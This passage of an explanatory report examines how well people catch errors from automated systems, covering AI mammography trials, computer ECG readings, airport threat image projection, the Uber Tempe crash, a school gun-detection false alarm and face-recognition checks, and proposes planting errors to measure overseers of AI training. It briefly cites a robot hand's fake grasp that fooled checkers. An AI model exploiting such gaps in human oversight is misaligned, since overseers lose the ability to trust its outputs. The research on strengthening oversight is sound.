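| Not recorded | 10 | 5 | 0 |

At the midpoint of each range, the reviews took about 12 hours in total. That is roughly one hour, or two to three hours of staff time, per extra cancer. A human second reader might spend about 19 hours per extra cancer, on the rough estimate given earlier for English screening. The AI saves time because people look again at only the eighth of the scans it flags.

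Longer reviews ended in recall more often, probably because reviewers spent more time on scans that already looked suspicious, so this doesn't show that longer looks would have found more cancers. The most common reason for dismissing a flag, in 54 percent of cases, was that the area had not changed noticeably since an earlier mammogram. Three-year follow-up is not yet available, so nobody knows how many of the dismissed flags were right.

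Results from routine use are also favourable. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection in Denmark rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings with AI, while recalls fell by about a fifth. In a German study of 463,094 women, detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. Neither comparison was randomised, so differences between the women or the radiologists may account for part of the gain.

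### Why screening can improve although false advice misleads people

In the reader studies, wrong AI answers often led radiologists to make mistakes. The trials can still succeed because they measure the result for all women, and most of the AI's answers are right. In the eye-tracking study by Taib and colleagues, median sensitivity fell by 32 points on cancers that the AI had failed to mark. If an AI system marks nine cancers in ten, a gain of 3.6 points on the marked cancers would make up for that loss.

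The procedures also limited the harm from wrong advice. In MASAI, radiologists were supposed to read each scan before displaying the AI's marks. In Stockholm, the first readings were independent of the AI. When radiologists recalled a woman because of a false alarm, further imaging and, if necessary, a biopsy usually revealed the mistake. People who rate image descriptions for AI training rarely have a comparable follow-up test to correct a wrong judgment.

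The MASAI trial used the prevalence effect. Hernström and colleagues wanted radiologists to know that cancer was rare among low-scoring scans and more common among high-scoring ones. They expected this knowledge to reduce false alarms in the low-scoring scans and missed cancers in the high-scoring ones.

The radiologists also did not simply defer to the AI. They recalled only 38.9 percent of the women in the highest-risk 1.2 percent, although their instructions were to recall all of these women except those whose finding was an obvious false alarm. But MASAI did not report how often the radiologists caught the AI's errors, so its success is weak evidence of how reliable their verdicts would be as a reward signal.

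*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review, advises against combining the main trials into one estimate because they addressed different questions. MASAI tested a whole procedure, in which AI both sorted the scans and marked suspicious areas, so its results can't show how much each part contributed.

### Heart traces

For decades, doctors have checked computer readings of electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. The computer prints a suggested diagnosis, and the doctor is supposed to confirm or correct it.

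Lindow, Kron and colleagues (2019), in *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, examined 988 ECGs on which the computer had reported one of these two abnormal heart rhythms. Two experienced readers checked each trace, and a third joined them to settle the diagnosis when the computer seemed wrong. They found 89 errors. The doctors' own readings were on record for 77 of these, and in 36 of those 77 the doctor had accepted the computer's mistake.

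Twelve patients started blood-thinning drugs they did not need. None of them had a major bleed, and five later received a correct diagnosis. In nine cases the doctor asked a cardiologist, who corrected the computer every time. But doctors may have asked for help mainly when they already had doubts.

Some errors required specialist knowledge to spot. In one trace, the computer had mistaken a patient's leg movements for an abnormal rhythm. The clue was that the disturbance did not appear in lead I, which measures the voltage between the two arms. A doctor who did not know what that absence meant could look at the whole trace and still miss the error.

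Lindow and colleagues also describe earlier studies, which found very different correction rates:

| Study | Setting | Wrong computer readings corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Hwan Bae and colleagues | Hospital | 85% |
| Bogun and colleagues | Hospital | 76% |
| Lindow and colleagues | Primary care | 53% |
| Hillson and colleagues | Simulated cases, two ECGs | 24% and 10% |

Expertise may explain part of the variation, but the computers and the errors also differed. The studies of abnormal rhythms selected cases in which the computer had reported one, so they don't show how often doctors missed a rhythm problem that the computer had also missed.

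A randomised experiment by Tsai and colleagues measured the computer's influence more directly. Showing trainee doctors the computer's reading raised their accuracy from 53 to 68 percent when the reading was right and lowered it from 57 to 48 percent when the reading was wrong. On these figures, computer readings would improve average accuracy unless more than about 62 percent of them were wrong.

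Errors in automatic ECG readings remain common. Kraik, Dykiert and colleagues (2025), in *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation*, found them in about 39 percent of readings from 526 patients. That figure covers only the machines' performance. *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* notes that research has mostly compared algorithms with experts, and that much less is known about how doctors change the readings in practice.

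### Planted threats in airport screening

Airports can measure what their screeners miss without waiting for a real attack. Threat image projection software occasionally inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. It then displays a message telling the screener either that the threat they flagged was fictitious or that they missed one. The correct answer is certain because the software inserted the threat.

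The method also makes threats seem more common, which should counteract the prevalence effect, and gives screeners feedback they would almost never get from real bombs. Airports combine it with limits on working time. Under EU rules, screeners of cabin baggage should not normally review images for more than 20 minutes without a break of at least 10 minutes from the task.

Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, recommend pooling enough results to judge a screener reliably and using a large library of threats that represents what screeners need to find. With a small library, screeners could learn to recognise particular pictures, and their scores would overstate how well they detect other threats.

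Planted images test only how well a screener reads the X-ray screen. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover US government testers got mock explosives or banned weapons past airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Those tests covered the whole checkpoint, including body searches, so the result doesn't measure X-ray reading alone. A screener could score very well on planted images while a weapon hidden under someone's clothes got through the checkpoint.

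### Planted errors for people who check AI

Developers could measure their overseers in much the same way. They could take a description that careful inspection has shown to be correct, change one detail, and mix it into the overseers' ordinary work. Deleting a true finding would test whether overseers notice omissions. Including correct descriptions unaltered would show how often overseers reject true claims.

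The number of planted errors determines how precise the measurement is. If an overseer's true catch rate is 80 percent, chance alone produces roughly these margins of error:

| Planted errors | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| 25 | ±16 points |
| 100 | ±8 points |
| 400 | ±4 points |

If one description in 50 contains a planted error, an overseer has to check 5,000 descriptions to encounter 100 errors, which takes about 28 hours at 20 seconds each. Developers could therefore measure an overseer's average detection rate over a week or so, but would struggle to detect a decline in one person's rate during an afternoon. Pooling many overseers' results by time of day would help.

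A bigger weakness is that people can plant only the kinds of error they have already thought of, and they might not think of one like the robot hand's fake grasp. Planted errors may also look different from natural ones. An object pasted into an X-ray image of a bag can have odd edges, and a changed word can clash with the rest of a sentence, so overseers may learn to spot the tampering without checking what the image shows.

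Developers could reduce this problem by having experts thoroughly inspect a random sample of the outputs that ordinary overseers approved. The errors they find would show what overseers miss in real outputs, and developers could use them as new errors to plant. Developers would need to repeat this during training, because the model's errors change as it learns. The inspections would still miss errors that the experts can't see.

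### The test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's self-driving division struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A human operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the automated system failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash and published its report in 2019, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. The car's data logs and a camera facing the operator allowed investigators to reconstruct the last few seconds:

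| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | The system detects Herzberg but classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 s | The classification changes several times between vehicle, bicycle and "other" |
| 1.2 s | The system identifies a collision hazard but delays its response for one second, as designed |
| About 1 s | The operator looks back at the road |
| 0.2 s | The system sounds an alert and begins to slow the car |
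| 0.02 s | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time its classification of her changed, the system discarded her earlier positions, which made it harder to predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had designed the one-second delay to prevent hard braking after false alarms.

The Board concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road, because a mobile phone had distracted her throughout the trip. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The Board also blamed Uber for having inadequate safety procedures, overseeing its operators poorly and failing to address automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that usually works.

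Uber had recordings that could have revealed the problem, but it rarely reviewed them. Several months earlier, it had also reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. The operator's job was much like Mackworth's vigilance task. Uber could not safely plant a fictitious pedestrian on a road, as an airport can plant a fictitious threat, but it could have used the camera to check whether operators were looking at the road. After the crash, it returned to two operators and added a system that monitored their attention in real time.

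This crash shows that a person assigned to watch may not be looking when it matters. A single crash can't show how often operators look away or how often attentive ones step in successfully. A developer who counted the absence of an intervention as approval would have recorded this operator as approving of the car's driving until the last moment.

### The snack bag in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, an AI system that scans security camera footage for guns raised an alert at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Armed police handcuffed and searched a 16-year-old student but found no weapon. The system had apparently mistaken a crisp packet for a gun.

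People had already reviewed the alert. Omnilert, the company behind the system, told the BBC that its team had looked at the image and passed it to the school district's safety team within seconds. In a letter to families, the school's principal wrote that the district's security department had quickly reviewed the alert and cancelled it after confirming there was no weapon. The principal nevertheless reported the matter to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct for support. According to news reports, the principal had not realised the alert had been cancelled.

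The company's reviewers therefore let the false claim through. The district's reviewers caught it, but this did not stop the police because the alert and its cancellation were sent separately. If the system had withheld the alert from the principal until the district finished its review, she would have had nothing to report. But in a real shooting, people could die during that delay, so a school has to decide how long to hold an alert for review.

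The case also shows why developers should record verdicts at each stage. If they treated the police's arrival as evidence that the alert was correct, they would reward the system for a mistake that a reviewer had already identified. The search gave a reliable answer here, but a single incident doesn't show how many false alerts reviewers stop overall.

### Confirming face-recognition matches

Face-recognition software compares a photograph with a database and returns the people who look most like it. Police and passport officers then decide whether any of them is the right person. This inspection is hard because the software has already removed nearly everyone who looks clearly different.

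White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested people on candidate lists from a system that screens passport applications. The researchers knew which photographs showed the same person. Participants made errors on more than half of the adult faces and more than 60 percent of the children's faces. Passport officers who used the software in their daily work did no better than students, but a group of highly trained facial examiners did 20 percentage points better. Experience alone may not help if officers seldom learn which of their decisions were wrong.

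The software's verdict can also influence the person checking it. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (2020), Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin asked volunteers to judge pairs of faces, some of which carried a label saying they showed the same person or different people. The labels changed the volunteers' answers, whether the labels were attributed to a computer or a human. They shifted how readily volunteers judged two faces to be the same person (the criterion, c), but not how well volunteers could tell matching from non-matching pairs (d′).

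This suggests that telling officers to look harder may not remove the software's influence. Police could instead ask an officer to compare the photographs before seeing the software's result, and mix in pairs known not to match.

#### A check that was not independent

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a shop theft he had not committed. Face-recognition software had matched an image from the shop's security video with his old driving licence photograph. Police put his photograph in a line-up, and a security contractor picked him out. The contractor had not witnessed the theft and had only watched the same video.

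The contractor's choice added little evidence beyond the software's match. The software had selected Williams because he resembled the man in the video, so anyone who compared the line-up with that video was likely to choose him. Information about where Williams had been at the time would have been a better check, since it doesn't depend on resemblance. Prosecutors dropped the case. In a 2024 settlement, Detroit police agreed not to arrest people based solely on a face-recognition result, or on a line-up that directly follows from one.

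Wrongful arrests come to light when the suspect can prove the mistake. The known cases show how human checks fail but not how often, because public records don't include the number of false matches that officers correctly rejected.

#### Two people must agree

Under Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act, organisations that use high-risk systems for remote biometric identification may not act on a match until at least two people have separately verified and confirmed it. These people must have the necessary competence, training and authority. The rule doesn't cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as passport gates.

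The two-person requirement also does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. This exception could remove the check in some of the settings where a false match does the most harm.

How much a second overseer helps depends on whether both people make the same mistakes. Hiding the first person's decision from the second would remove one source of shared error, but both would still be comparing the same two faces, and a strong resemblance could easily mislead them both.

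The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone it and the Act's other rules for this class of high-risk systems until 2 December 2027.
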